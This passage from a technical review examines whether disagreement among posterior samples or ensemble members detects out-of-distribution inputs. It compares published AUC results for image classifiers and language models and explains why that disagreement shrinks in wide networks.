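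Another possibility is that the networks sampled for CIFAR-10 were nearly identical. Raina addressed this problem in the logit-disagreement tests by widening the weight distribution. If a posterior approximation is that narrow, disagreement among its samples is weak evidence of how a broader sample of plausible networks would behave.

### Five networks on ImageNet

A deep ensemble gave a similar result, which narrow sampling cannot explain. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) independently trained five 50-layer networks on 200 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-200). They tested the networks on nine OOD datasets, including ImageNet classes similar to the training classes, plants and animals from iNaturalist, medical images and random noise.

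Besides entropy, they used a score called energy:

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Energy is low when at least one logit is large. Logits of 10, 0 and 0 give about −10, and logits of 2, 1 and 0 give about −2.4, so the second input looks more likely to be out-of-distribution. Unlike the softmax probabilities, energy changes when all the logits rise or fall by the same amount.

| Score | Mean AUC, nine datasets | iNaturalist | Similar ImageNet classes |
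|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one network | 0.860 | 0.896 | 0.782 |
| Energy, one network | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.760 |
| Mutual information, five networks | 0.835 | 0.820 | 0.779 |
| Predictive entropy, five networks | 0.882 | 0.911 | 0.797 |
| Average entropy, five networks | 0.881 | 0.917 | 0.798 |
| Average energy, five networks | 0.902 | 0.924 | 0.776 |

Mutual information from five networks did worse than the entropy of a single network. On iNaturalist, its FPR95 was 90%, against 59% for the single network. One network scored by energy had a slightly higher mean AUC than five networks scored by predictive entropy, so changing the score improved the mean AUC more than adding four networks did. On the similar ImageNet classes, however, energy was the worst of the three single-network scores tested.

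Xia and Bouganis attribute the failure to the average entropy that mutual information subtracts. The individual networks gave uncertain predictions on most of the OOD images, and predictions that are all uncertain cannot differ much from one another.

Suppose two networks sort photographs into four classes. For an OOD photograph, one gives the classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. For a difficult ID photograph, one gives 0.95 to "cat" and 0.05 to "dog", and the other gives the reverse.

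| Photograph | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Summed class variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD, both networks unsure | 2.00 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| ID, each network confident | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.405 |

The networks rank the four classes of the OOD photograph in opposite orders, yet both disagreement scores rate it as more familiar than the in-distribution photograph. Predictive entropy correctly rates it as less familiar. This problem is at least as bad for posterior sample variance as for mutual information when the detector computes the variance from class probabilities.

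Xia and Bouganis tested whether disagreement adds information beyond average entropy by comparing images with the same average entropy. They found that mutual information was distributed much the same way for ID and OOD images. Textures were a mild exception, with slightly more disagreement than ID images of the same average entropy, and predictive entropy detected them better than average entropy did.

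ImageNet-O was an exception. Its creators had selected OOD images on which a trained network was confident, and mutual information detected them better than any other score tested. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the individual networks were more confident on these images, which left more room for their predictions to differ. The case is unusual but important, because the entropy of one network's prediction cannot detect confident errors.

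Ensembles beat single networks even though disagreement contributes so little. Xia and Bouganis argue that each network is itself a detector and makes different mistakes, so averaging the networks' scores reduces the errors. For example, one network may be too confident about an unfamiliar bird and another about an unfamiliar mushroom. The results support this explanation, since average entropy, which has no disagreement term, raised the mean AUC from 0.860 to 0.881, and predictive entropy, which has one, reached only 0.882.

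They also use Jensen's inequality to prove that if the same linear formula turns each network's score into a probability that the input is OOD, the log loss of the averaged probability is at most the networks' average log loss. This guarantees an improvement over a typical network but not over the best one, and it concerns log loss rather than AUC. Because the argument applies to any score, they also averaged the networks' energy scores, which gave their best result.

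### Mutual information against class variance

The 2025 comparison by Hofman and colleagues does not contradict this. It found mutual information to be the best of three epistemic scores, but the other two, the summed class variance and a score based on counting wrong answers, also measured disagreement. The comparison did not include an entropy score or a single network.

On CIFAR-10, with an ensemble of five 18-layer networks, class variance and mutual information performed almost equally well. Mutual information had AUCs of 0.860 on CIFAR-100, 0.856 on scenes and 0.872 on house numbers, and class variance was at most 0.01 lower. A third score was about 0.1 lower on each dataset.

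With more classes, the variance could be a very poor detector. A pretrained ImageNet classifier with dropout before its last layer detected house numbers with an AUC of 0.969 using mutual information, but only 0.580 using the class variance. For a classifier of 101 kinds of food, also with dropout, the AUCs were 0.971 and 0.785. The gap was much smaller with last-layer Laplace samples, at 0.994 against 0.956 for ImageNet and 0.999 against 0.995 for food.

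A likely reason is that variance is insensitive to improbable classes, and an unsure classifier with a thousand classes gives tiny probabilities to most of them. Suppose one sample gives 0.0015 to half of 1,000 classes and 0.0005 to the other half, and a second sample does the reverse. Every class has a standard deviation of 0.0005, so the variances add up to 0.00025. For an ordinary ID photograph, two samples might give the top class 0.9 and 0.8 and a second class the rest, for a summed variance of 0.005, which is 20 times higher. Mutual information ranks the two inputs correctly, with 0.19 bits for the first and 0.014 for the second.

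Some of the AUCs close to 1 probably overstate how well the detector works. The house-number and CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels wide and are greatly enlarged for a classifier trained on full-size photographs. The resulting blur alone could make them easy to recognise as unfamiliar. On ImageNet-O, which lacks this cue, mutual information had an AUC of 0.711 with dropout and 0.789 with Laplace.

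Hofman and colleagues warn against concluding from their result that mutual information outperforms other scores in general. An AUC depends on both the score and the chosen OOD images, so another kind of shift could favour another score.

### A broader benchmark

In *probly*, a paper named after its software library for uncertainty estimation, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods. They used a 50-layer network on ImageNet and an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, trained each method three times, and scored inputs by the measure of epistemic uncertainty that the method's inventors had used. For the sampling methods in the table below, that measure was mutual information.

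| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Laplace | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Dropout, 100 runs | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Mean-field network, 100 samples | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |

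The deep ensemble beat the single network in all four columns. Its AUC was 0.041 higher on the far ImageNet datasets (iNaturalist and textures) but only 0.006 higher on the near ones. Dropout and the mean-field network did no better than the single network on ImageNet and clearly worse on CIFAR-10, so whether a method was called Bayesian did not predict a higher AUC here.

Ensemble disagreement detected unfamiliar inputs better than a single network in the *probly* benchmark, but worse in Xia and Bouganis's earlier ImageNet test. The disagreement scores were about equally good in both. Mutual information had an AUC of 0.820 on iNaturalist in the earlier test, and the same value averaged over iNaturalist and textures in the *probly* benchmark. Xia and Bouganis's single networks had AUCs of 0.896 on iNaturalist and 0.887 on textures, while the single network in the *probly* benchmark averaged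 0.779. One test used 200 classes and the other 1,000, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the reversal seems to come more from a weaker single network than from better disagreement.

Results with temperature scaling support the same conclusion. This method uses no posterior samples. It divides all the logits of a trained network by one constant, fitted on held-out ID data, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme. On the far ImageNet datasets, it closed more than half of the gap between the single network and the ensemble, and on the near ones, the scaled network outperformed the ensemble. Since temperature scaling takes almost no computation, it makes sense to apply it before comparing an ensemble with a single network.

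The credal wrapper, a different way of scoring the same ensemble, gave the best results. It records the lowest and highest probability that the ten trained networks give to each class. It then finds the largest and smallest entropy among all sets of class probabilities within those limits, and uses the difference as its score. This raised the AUC from 0.928 to 0.952 on far CIFAR-10 and from 0.783 to 0.800 on near ImageNet.

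The credal score reacts strongly when a single network disagrees with the rest. If nine networks give "3" a probability of 0.95 and the tenth gives it 0.05, the mutual information is 0.30 bits. If the networks split evenly between those two values, it is 0.71 bits. The credal score is 0.71 bits in both cases because it depends only on the highest and lowest probabilities. That could be why it does better with ten networks, although the benchmark doesn't test this explanation. This dependence also means that the score will change as networks are added.

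In the same benchmark, full ensembles took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet, compared with 3 hours for a single network. Ensembling only the last layer takes less training, but the last-layer ensemble of ten had an AUC of 0.50 on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, presumably because the ten layers learned nearly the same thing.

For OOD detection, the *probly* benchmark compares only the epistemic part of each method's uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether the deep ensemble would have done even better with predictive entropy or average energy, as the older test would suggest.

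### Language models

The evidence for language models is more limited, but it includes the clearest case in which disagreement detected OOD inputs better than total uncertainty did. Duffield and colleagues fine-tuned the last attention layer of Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, on science textbooks. They ran ten parallel chains of stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a relative of SGLD that adds momentum, and kept the final weights of each. The ID inputs were 100 scientific statements in English with the last word removed, and the OOD inputs were the same statements in Samoan.

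| Model | Score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | Entropy | 0.62 |
| One fine-tuned model | Entropy | 0.80 |
| Ten parallel chains | Predictive entropy | 0.90 |
| Ten parallel chains | Mutual information | 0.95 |
| One long chain | Predictive entropy | 0.85 |
| One long chain | Mutual information | 0.17 |

Disagreement should do better on text than on photographs because text is more ambiguous. An ID image usually has low entropy because it has one right label, such as "cat", but an English sentence often has several reasonable next words, so entropy is high even on familiar text. Subtracting the average entropy of the samples removes the effect of this ambiguity.

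The test used only 100 inputs in each group. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the standard error is about 0.016 for an AUC of 0.95 and 0.023 for an AUC of 0.90. Both AUCs come from the same statements, so the difference between them may be more certain than these standard errors suggest, but it comes from a single set of ten chains. Samoan is also very easy to detect as OOD, since a simple language detector would catch it. A science question from an unfamiliar field would be a more informative test.

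The detector failed in the bottom row of the table, where the samples came from one long chain. The Samoan text had lower mutual information than the English text in about 83% of pairs. Duffield and colleagues suspect that the chain stayed near one mode, so its samples were too alike. That would explain low disagreement on Samoan, but not why it was lower than on English. The same model and score gave an AUC of 0.95 or 0.17 depending on how the researchers collected the samples.

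Fine-tuning a whole layer still takes a lot of computation, so most recent Bayesian work on language models uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each chosen weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 16,384 adjustable numbers instead of about a million, so its posterior is much easier to approximate.

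*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) shows how much the prior on that correction matters for detection. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on 64 to 4,096 examples to judge whether reviews were positive or to sort news articles by topic. For OOD text, they gave the review classifiers news and the news classifier film reviews. They fitted a Laplace approximation to each fine-tuned model and scored inputs by mutual information.

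Their contribution is a way to choose the prior variance before fine-tuning starts. If one shared correction to the weights is going to explain the labels, the original model's errors on different examples should be related:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_n r_m] \approx \theta\,\langle g_n, g_m\rangle$$

Here $r_n$ is the difference between the label of example $n$ and the original model's prediction, and $g_n$ is the gradient of that prediction with respect to the weights. When two examples have similar gradients, a change to the weights moves both predictions in the same direction, so their errors should tend to have the same sign. The strength of this tendency gives $\theta$, which determines how large a correction the prior should allow.

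On the three review tasks, this choice gave average AUCs between 0.79 and 0.81 at every training-set size. It beat the standard Bayesian choice, which maximises the probability of the training labels, in all 34 runs, and the difference was largest with 64 examples. It also beat a search over held-out data in 30 of the 34. On the news task, its AUC was between 0.83 and 0.90. The search scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher there, and the standard choice was best with 4,096 examples. All the methods used the same fine-tuned weights and the same approximation, so these differences come from the prior variance alone.

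The detector's AUC on the review tasks is only about 0.80, which is unimpressive given how plainly reviews differ from news articles. The paper gives no AUC for ordinary entropy, so it cannot show that a posterior over the correction helps. It does show that anyone who uses one should be careful with the prior.

Results labelled "OOD" don't always measure detection. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), for example, reports the best OOD accuracy on five of six datasets, but that accuracy measures how often the model answers unfamiliar questions correctly. A model could be good at answering such questions and bad at detecting that they are unfamiliar, or the reverse.

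### Why the results conflict

The table compares the disagreement scores with the simpler alternatives where the tests include them. Values for several OOD datasets are averages, and all the disagreement scores are mutual information.

| Test | Samples | Disagreement | Predictive entropy | Entropy or baseline score, one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and Schmah, 5,000 digits | 500, mean-field | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.794 |
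| Raina and Schmah, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 500, mean-field | 0.687 | 0.912 | 0.905 |
| Xia and Bouganis, ImageNet-200 | 5 networks | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.860 |
| Hofman and colleagues in 2025, CIFAR-10 | 5 networks | 0.863 | Not tested | Not tested |
| *probly*, ImageNet, near | 10 networks | 0.783 | Not tested | 0.777 |
| *probly*, ImageNet, far | 10 networks | 0.820 | Not tested | 0.779 |
| Duffield and colleagues, Llama 3 | 10 parallel chains | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
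| *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, reviews | Laplace | 0.79 to 0.81 | Not tested | Not tested |

Disagreement did better than entropy on text and worse on photographs, probably because the ID text was more ambiguous. When familiar inputs have one clear answer, high entropy suggests that an input is unfamiliar, so subtracting the uncertainty that all the samples share discards useful information. That shared uncertainty is mostly noise when familiar inputs have many acceptable answers. The Dirty-MNIST experiments showed the same effect earlier with deliberately ambiguous digits.

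The confidence of individual samples on OOD inputs also matters, because disagreement can only be large if at least some samples are confident, as they seem to be on ImageNet-O. On the other ImageNet-200 tests, the networks were mostly all uncertain, and entropy was enough to detect the OOD inputs.

The quality of the samples can matter more than either effect. The two Llama 3 results differ by 0.78, although both used the same score and the same text. On CIFAR-10, mutual information detected pictures of scenes with an AUC of 0.608 using Raina and Schmah's narrow approximation and 0.856 using the five separately trained networks of Hofman and colleagues. Hofman and colleagues also had ten times as many training images, so the sampling method may not explain all of the difference.

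The benefit of using disagreement also seemed to depend on the single network it was compared with. It looked largest against an overfitted digit classifier and an ImageNet network whose probabilities needed rescaling, and smallest against well-trained networks that were already good detectors. A reported gain over "the baseline" is hard to interpret without knowing how good that baseline was.

None of these tests used the variance of the logits. Logits don't saturate as probabilities do, and their variance would not shrink merely because every sample gives an uncertain prediction. Logit variance may do better than mutual information on photographs, but we can't tell from these results. If a detector already has its posterior samples, it is sensible to compute logit variance, mutual information, predictive entropy and average energy from the same outputs and compare them on validation data,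 since this requires no further runs of the network.

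## How disagreement shrinks in large models and with little data

In experiments, posterior samples often disagree less as the network grows or the training set shrinks. In some cases, a detector then ranks OOD inputs as more likely to be in-distribution than ID inputs. Disagreement should instead increase, because a larger network can fit the same training data in more ways, and a smaller training set rules out fewer possible fits.

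One weakness of this expectation is that more weight settings that fit the data need not mean more functions that fit, and the detector compares only outputs. Swapping two hidden units, along with the weights attached to them, gives a new setting but the same function. A layer of 64 units has about $10^{89}$ such orderings, and none of them adds any disagreement. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) attributes part of the uncertainty about a large network's weights to redundancy, meaning that the data cannot single out one setting.

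### Two regions where the detector fails

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) tested the expectation on networks with two hidden layers. They varied the number of hidden units and the number of training images, and measured mutual information with ensembles of 10 networks and, separately, with 30 runs of Monte Carlo dropout.

On MNIST, more training images reduced the disagreement on test digits, as expected, but adding hidden units also reduced it when the training set was fixed. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was highest along a diagonal band from small networks with few images to large networks with many. It was low for large networks with few images, where it should have been highest. Accuracy did not reveal this problem, because larger networks were generally more accurate.

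With house numbers from SVHN as the OOD images, the AUC for the CIFAR-10 networks fell below 0.5 in two regions:

- Large networks trained on few images, where disagreement was unexpectedly low.
- Small networks trained on many images. Their disagreement was low on CIFAR-10 images, as it should be, but even lower on the house numbers.

Large networks trained on many images, the case closest to ordinary practice, detected the house numbers well. On MNIST, the ensembles' average disagreement was higher for clothing than for digits at every network size, but the gap narrowed as the networks grew.

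Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation for the failure of the small networks. One possible explanation comes from the earlier linear model, whose variance was lowest at (0, 0), where it had no training data. House-number images tend to have less contrast than CIFAR-10 photographs, so they may lie closer to the centre of pixel space, where a simple network's outputs vary less. The experiments don't test this explanation.

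The researchers also trained ensembles of ten 18-layer convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. Above about 1,000 training images, disagreement fell as the training set grew. Below that, it rose with more data and was about as high on images the ensemble classified correctly as on those it misclassified, so it gave almost no indication of which predictions to trust.

### Averages of many networks agree

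Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes an explanation that starts with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose that, for one input, the probability of a class has a variance of 0.04 across independently trained networks. If we split the networks into groups of $M$ and average the predictions in each group, the averages have a variance of $0.04/M$, which is 0.004 for groups of 10 and 0.0004 for groups of 100. As the groups grow, the disagreement between their averages approaches zero.

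The individual networks still disagree as much as before. With groups of 10, the total variance of 0.04 consists of 0.004 between the groups and 0.036 within them. A detector that receives only the group averages misses the 0.036.

Kirsch's implicit ensembling hypothesis is that blocks of units in a wide network behave like separate small networks. Each layer adds up contributions from the units of the layer before, so the wide network's output would already be an average over these small networks, and an ensemble of wide networks would be an ensemble of ensembles.

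Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove something close to this for random-feature models. These are networks with a random, fixed hidden layer, in which training adjusts only the output weights. If each model has more features than there are training points, and training starts from output weights of zero, the average of infinitely many models equals a single infinitely wide one. The variance between models then measures how much a model's prediction would change if it became infinitely wide, so it shrinks as the models grow. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance is

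$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] = \frac{c\,r^2(x)}{D - N - 1},$$

where $D$ is the number of features, $N$ is the number of training points, $c$ is the same for every input, and $r^2(x)$ is the posterior variance of the matching Gaussian process. With six training points, going from 200 to 2,000 features divides the variance by about 10 at every input. The ranking of the inputs stays the same, and so does the AUC. Features from ReLU units are not Gaussian, and Dern and colleagues found that the variance could then differ substantially from the pattern of $r^2(x)$.

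Kirsch tested explicit averaging by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. The paper's text and appendix describe the networks as 28-layer Wide ResNets, although a figure caption calls them ResNet-50s. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them on images of house numbers shrank towards zero, and the AUC slowly fell.

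Kirsch attributes the lower AUC to the loss of disagreement, but dividing every input's variance by the same number would not change the ranking, so it would not change the AUC. The number of groups also fell from 24 to 2, and a variance computed from only two predictions is very noisy. That noise probably explains at least part of the drop.

### Wider networks on digits

A second experiment varied the width of the networks. Kirsch trained ensembles of 10 networks on MNIST. The narrowest networks had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest had up to 128 times as many. The OOD images were clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

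| Width | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUC, mutual information | AUC, predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

In wider networks, disagreement was lower on both kinds of image, but detection was slightly better, probably because disagreement fell about fourfold on digits and only twofold on clothing. Average disagreement on clothing was about 6 times that on digits in the narrowest networks and 11 times in the widest.

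Each new model needs a new threshold. A threshold of 0.15 lies between the two averages for the narrowest networks but above both for the widest. Someone who kept it after switching to the wide ensemble would miss clothing that the old detector caught, and could easily overlook the mistake because false alarms on digits would also fall.

The experiment doesn't show that averaging inside the networks caused the fall in mutual information. Wider networks may instead make more confident predictions, which lowers mutual information through saturation. Measuring the variance of the logits would help separate the two explanations. Kirsch also says other explanations are possible.

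### Do infinitely wide networks all agree?

To support the hypothesis, Kirsch uses the theory of the neural tangent kernel. The kernel $\Theta(x, x')$ measures how much a small training step that changes the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$. It normally depends on a network's random starting weights, but with suitable scaling it becomes the same for every network as the width goes to infinity. Kirsch concludes that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function, whatever their starting weights, so their disagreement vanishes.

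The conclusion does not follow for networks trained in the standard way. They share a kernel, but each one starts from a different random function, and training removes only part of that difference. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the formula for an infinitely wide network trained to the end on squared error. With a single training input $x_1$ and label $y$, it reduces to

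$$f(x) = f_0(x) + q(x)\left(y - f_0(x_1)\right), \qquad q(x) = \frac{\Theta(x, x_1)}{\Theta(x_1, x_1)},$$

where $f_0$ is the function that the network computes before training. At the training input, $q$ is 1 and every network returns $y$. Elsewhere, the starting function does not cancel out.

Suppose the starting functions have a variance of 1 at both inputs and a covariance of 0.5, and $q(x)$ is 0.3. The variance across trained networks is then $1 - 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.3^2 = 0.79$. At an input where both the covariance and $q(x)$ are zero, training leaves the variance at 1.

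The exact posterior of an infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process, also keeps its variance. In this example, it is $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$ if the label has no noise. This is the smallest variance the ensemble can have, reached here when $q = 0.5$. The two variances generally differ, so, as He and colleagues explain, a standard ensemble is not a set of posterior samples, even at infinite width. To fix this, they add a fixed random function to each network before training. In the infinite-width limit, the trained networks are then exact samples from the posterior of a Gaussian process whose prior covariance is the tangent kernel.

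Disagreement vanishes as the networks get wider if every network starts from the zero function, as Dern and colleagues' random-feature models do. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, create this condition by subtracting each network's starting function from its output. The remaining variance comes from random differences between the networks' kernels and is inversely proportional to their width.

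They also tested how useful each source of variance is for detection. With networks trained on 1,000 digits, a standard ensemble detected images of clothing with an AUC of 0.971. Subtracting the starting functions lowered the AUC to 0.937, while keeping only the variation from the starting functions raised it to 0.978. But for a much larger convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, subtracting the starting functions improved detection on most of the OOD datasets. The variance that remains at infinite width is therefore not always the more useful part.

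The amount of disagreement also depends on how the weights are initialized. Young proves that in a linear model with more weights than training points, the variance across trained copies is proportional to the variance of their starting weights. In the earlier linear model with an unused feature, training never changes the weight on that feature. The variance at the input (1, 2) is therefore 4 if the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.04 if it is 0.1, even though both ensembles fit the training data equally well.

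The tangent kernel doesn't explain the MNIST result, which came from finite-width networks trained with a classification loss. Kirsch describes the connection between the two as speculative. Disagreement does fall, but the theory doesn't imply that it reaches zero.

### Tests on larger models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that disagreement often shrinks with size, but the rate and even the direction vary.

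In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters on MNIST and CIFAR-10, holding out three classes of each dataset as OOD inputs. As the networks grew, mutual information fell while accuracy and the AUC improved, much as in Kirsch's experiment. Average entropy also fell, but more slowly, so mutual information made up only about 20% of predictive entropy in the largest networks. Average entropy was often better than mutual information at detecting the held-out classes.

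Part of this decline follows from the definitions. Suppose nine of ten networks are certain that an image shows a "3", and the tenth gives "8" a probability of 0.01. The predictive entropy is 0.0114 bits, and mutual information makes up 29% of it. With two classes, this is the largest share ten networks can produce at that predictive entropy. As networks become more confident, more inputs have predictive entropy low enough for this limit to matter. A larger ensemble raises the limit, to 59% with 100 networks. Christensen and colleagues prove the limit for two classes and conjecture it for more, but they don't regard it as the only cause of the decline.

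The choice of sampling method can reverse the trend. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) compared convolutional networks with 12 to 60 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Disagreement rose with size with a form of variational inference, but not with Monte Carlo dropout. In vision transformers, another type of image network, it fell. They also fine-tuned Phi-2, a small language model, and found that its uncertainty stayed about the same however little fine-tuning data they used. They suggest that pretraining on a huge amount of text had already fixed most of its behaviour.

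For language models, the decline with size is slow. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared pairs of similar models from several public families and also trained small models of their own. They measured disagreement by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the pooled prediction and each member's prediction. It fell roughly as

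$$\text{disagreement} \propto (\text{number of parameters})^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.08 \text{ to } 0.20.$$

A model ten times larger has 17% to 37% less disagreement. Avoidable prediction error fell faster as models grew, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of it. In the larger public models, disagreement identified the passages with the most avoidable error better than entropy did. This is encouraging for large models, although the study didn't measure OOD detection. Disagreement was higher on specialised material, such as chess games and computer-checked proofs, than on web text.

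Shared training reduced disagreement much more than model size did. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained one model, then continued training several copies of it, each on the remaining data in a different order. Copies that separate after a fraction $s$ of the training lose about $0.857\,s^{0.445}$ of the disagreement found between independent models, or 63% if they separate halfway. Pairs that differed only in their low-rank corrections (LoRA) had a quarter to half as much disagreement as fully trained copies from the same starting point. Most low-compute ways of drawing posterior samples for a large language model start from one pretrained network, so their samples also disagree less than independent models would, whatever the model's size.

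### Recovering disagreement from one network

If a wide network contains many smaller ones, it should be possible to separate them. Kirsch tried this on a single MNIST network with 64 times the basic width. The method trains ten masks to differ as much as possible while each masked network still classifies the training digits well. Each mask keeps some rows and columns of every weight matrix and drops the rest. The weights do not change.

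The ten sub-models had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width, and their AUC on clothing came close to that of an ensemble of narrower networks. Extracting them restored disagreement, but their predictive entropy detected clothing less well than the original network's ordinary softmax entropy. The result is weak evidence for implicit ensembling, because searching for masks that differ as much as possible may create disagreement that played no part in the original network's predictions.

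For large pretrained image classifiers, Kirsch used a simpler method. These networks compute features for each patch of an image and average them just before the final prediction. Skipping the average gives a separate prediction for each patch in a single run, up to 49 for the convolutional networks and 256 for a transformer. On ImageNet-v2, a newer test set with the same classes, disagreement between the convolutional networks' patch predictions identified likely mistakes better than the original network's entropy did. Rescaling the logits with a temperature removed much of this advantage.

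This test used only familiar classes, so it doesn't show whether the method detects OOD images. Predictions from different patches can also differ for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about the model. For example, in an ordinary photograph of a dog on a lawn, some patches show only grass.

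## Why agreement between samples does not show that an input is familiar

Even perfect posterior samples can agree about an input that is nothing like the training data. Their agreement shows only that the training data determined which of the known labels to give. OOD detection concerns where the input came from, which a classifier's uncertainty about the known labels doesn't measure. Li and colleagues base their objection to OOD detection on this mismatch, and argue that no small change to the score can fix it.

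A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to learn the features that separate cats from dogs, but it doesn't need to learn those that separate animals from machines. Suppose pointed ears are the best clue, so every network that fits the training data treats sharp triangles as a sign of a cat. Every posterior sample then confidently classifies an airplane with swept-back wings as a cat. The variance is close to zero, so the detector accepts the airplane as familiar.

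### Unsure about familiar images, confident about unfamiliar ones

Li and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake on classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They picked out test photographs in which human annotators had found objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it. The networks were much less certain about these than about other test photographs, although all of them came from the training distribution. Uncertainty-based scores separated the ambiguous photographs from images of new classes with an AUC of only about 0.6.

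Detectors also often accepted OOD images as ID. On pictures of striped textures, the same kinds of score did about as well as guessing. With its threshold set to accept 95% of the ID images, a detector based on softmax confidence accepted an average of 66.5% of the OOD images across 14 models and three OOD datasets. The largest model, pretrained on 142 million images, still accepted 48% of the textures and 56% of the images of new classes.

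In a smaller experiment similar to the airplane example, a small network trained to separate cars from trucks was shown dogs. It labelled them as trucks with high confidence, almost indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks.

These tests used single networks. Posterior samples could still disagree on images where each sample is confident, as seemed to happen on ImageNet-O. But they cannot disagree if they all rely on features that are the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. In another test, an 18-layer network learned to separate airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but its internal features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A detector that measured Mahalanobis distance between features had an AUC of 0.537. Last-layer Laplace would therefore assign the same variance to a dog image and a cat image that share the same features.

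To estimate how much of the error comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which gave it information that a real detector lacks. Even with the largest model, its AUC on images of new classes was below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might reduce it, and so might an ensemble in which each network learns its own features.

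### What more training data does to the variance

Li and colleagues apply the same objection to Bayesian methods and deep ensembles. These methods produce a distribution over predictions instead of a single prediction, but they still predict only the label. With unlimited ID data, Li and colleagues argue, the posterior would narrow to a single model, so the samples would agree on every input and epistemic uncertainty would vanish. An airplane would still be OOD for a model trained only on pictures of cats and dogs, so agreement between the samples does not show that an input is familiar.

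In one illustration, a linear layer used features from a pretrained network to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, and a Laplace approximation gave the posterior over the layer's weights. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and detection performance fell toward that of a single network.

This result may depend on the score, which was the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction. In the earlier linear model with two features, the second feature could instead vary slightly in training, taking the values 0.1 and −0.1 equally often.

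| Training points | Variance at the familiar input (1, 0.1) | Variance at the unfamiliar input (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.015 | 2.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.0004 |

The variance at the unfamiliar input falls about 5,000-fold, but it is still 200 times the variance at the familiar one, compared with 135 times before. A detector that uses the variance would separate the two inputs just as easily with a new threshold. In a classifier, a variance this small would leave the averaged confidence almost the same as a single network's.

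The variance didn't vanish in Young's example or in the original version of this model, which had an unused second feature. Li and colleagues are right that samples can come to agree on unfamiliar inputs, but their claim that epistemic methods get worse with more data doesn't hold for every model and score.

### The best score for each purpose

Paplhám and colleagues state the objection mathematically by comparing the best possible score for OOD detection with the quantity that posterior variance estimates.

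Let $p_I(x)$ and $p_O(x)$ be the densities of ID and OOD inputs, and let $C(x)$ be 1 if a detector flags $x$ and 0 if it does not. Consider the rule $C^*$ that flags $x$ when $p_O(x) > \tau\,p_I(x)$, and compare it with any other rule $C$ whose false-positive rate is no higher. At every input,

$$\left(C^*(x) - C(x)\right)\left(p_O(x) - \tau\,p_I(x)\right) \ge 0,$$

because $C^*$ is 1 wherever the second factor is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. Integrating over all inputs gives

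$$\text{TPR}^* - \text{TPR} \ge \tau\left(\text{FPR}^* - \text{FPR}\right) \ge 0.$$

No such rule catches more OOD inputs than $C^*$, which proves the Neyman–Pearson lemma for the likelihood ratio $p_O(x)/p_I(x)$.

Posterior variance is the answer to a different problem. Suppose the label at $x$ has mean $f^*(x)$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of a prediction $a$ is then

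$$\sigma^2 + \left(a - f^*(x)\right)^2.$$

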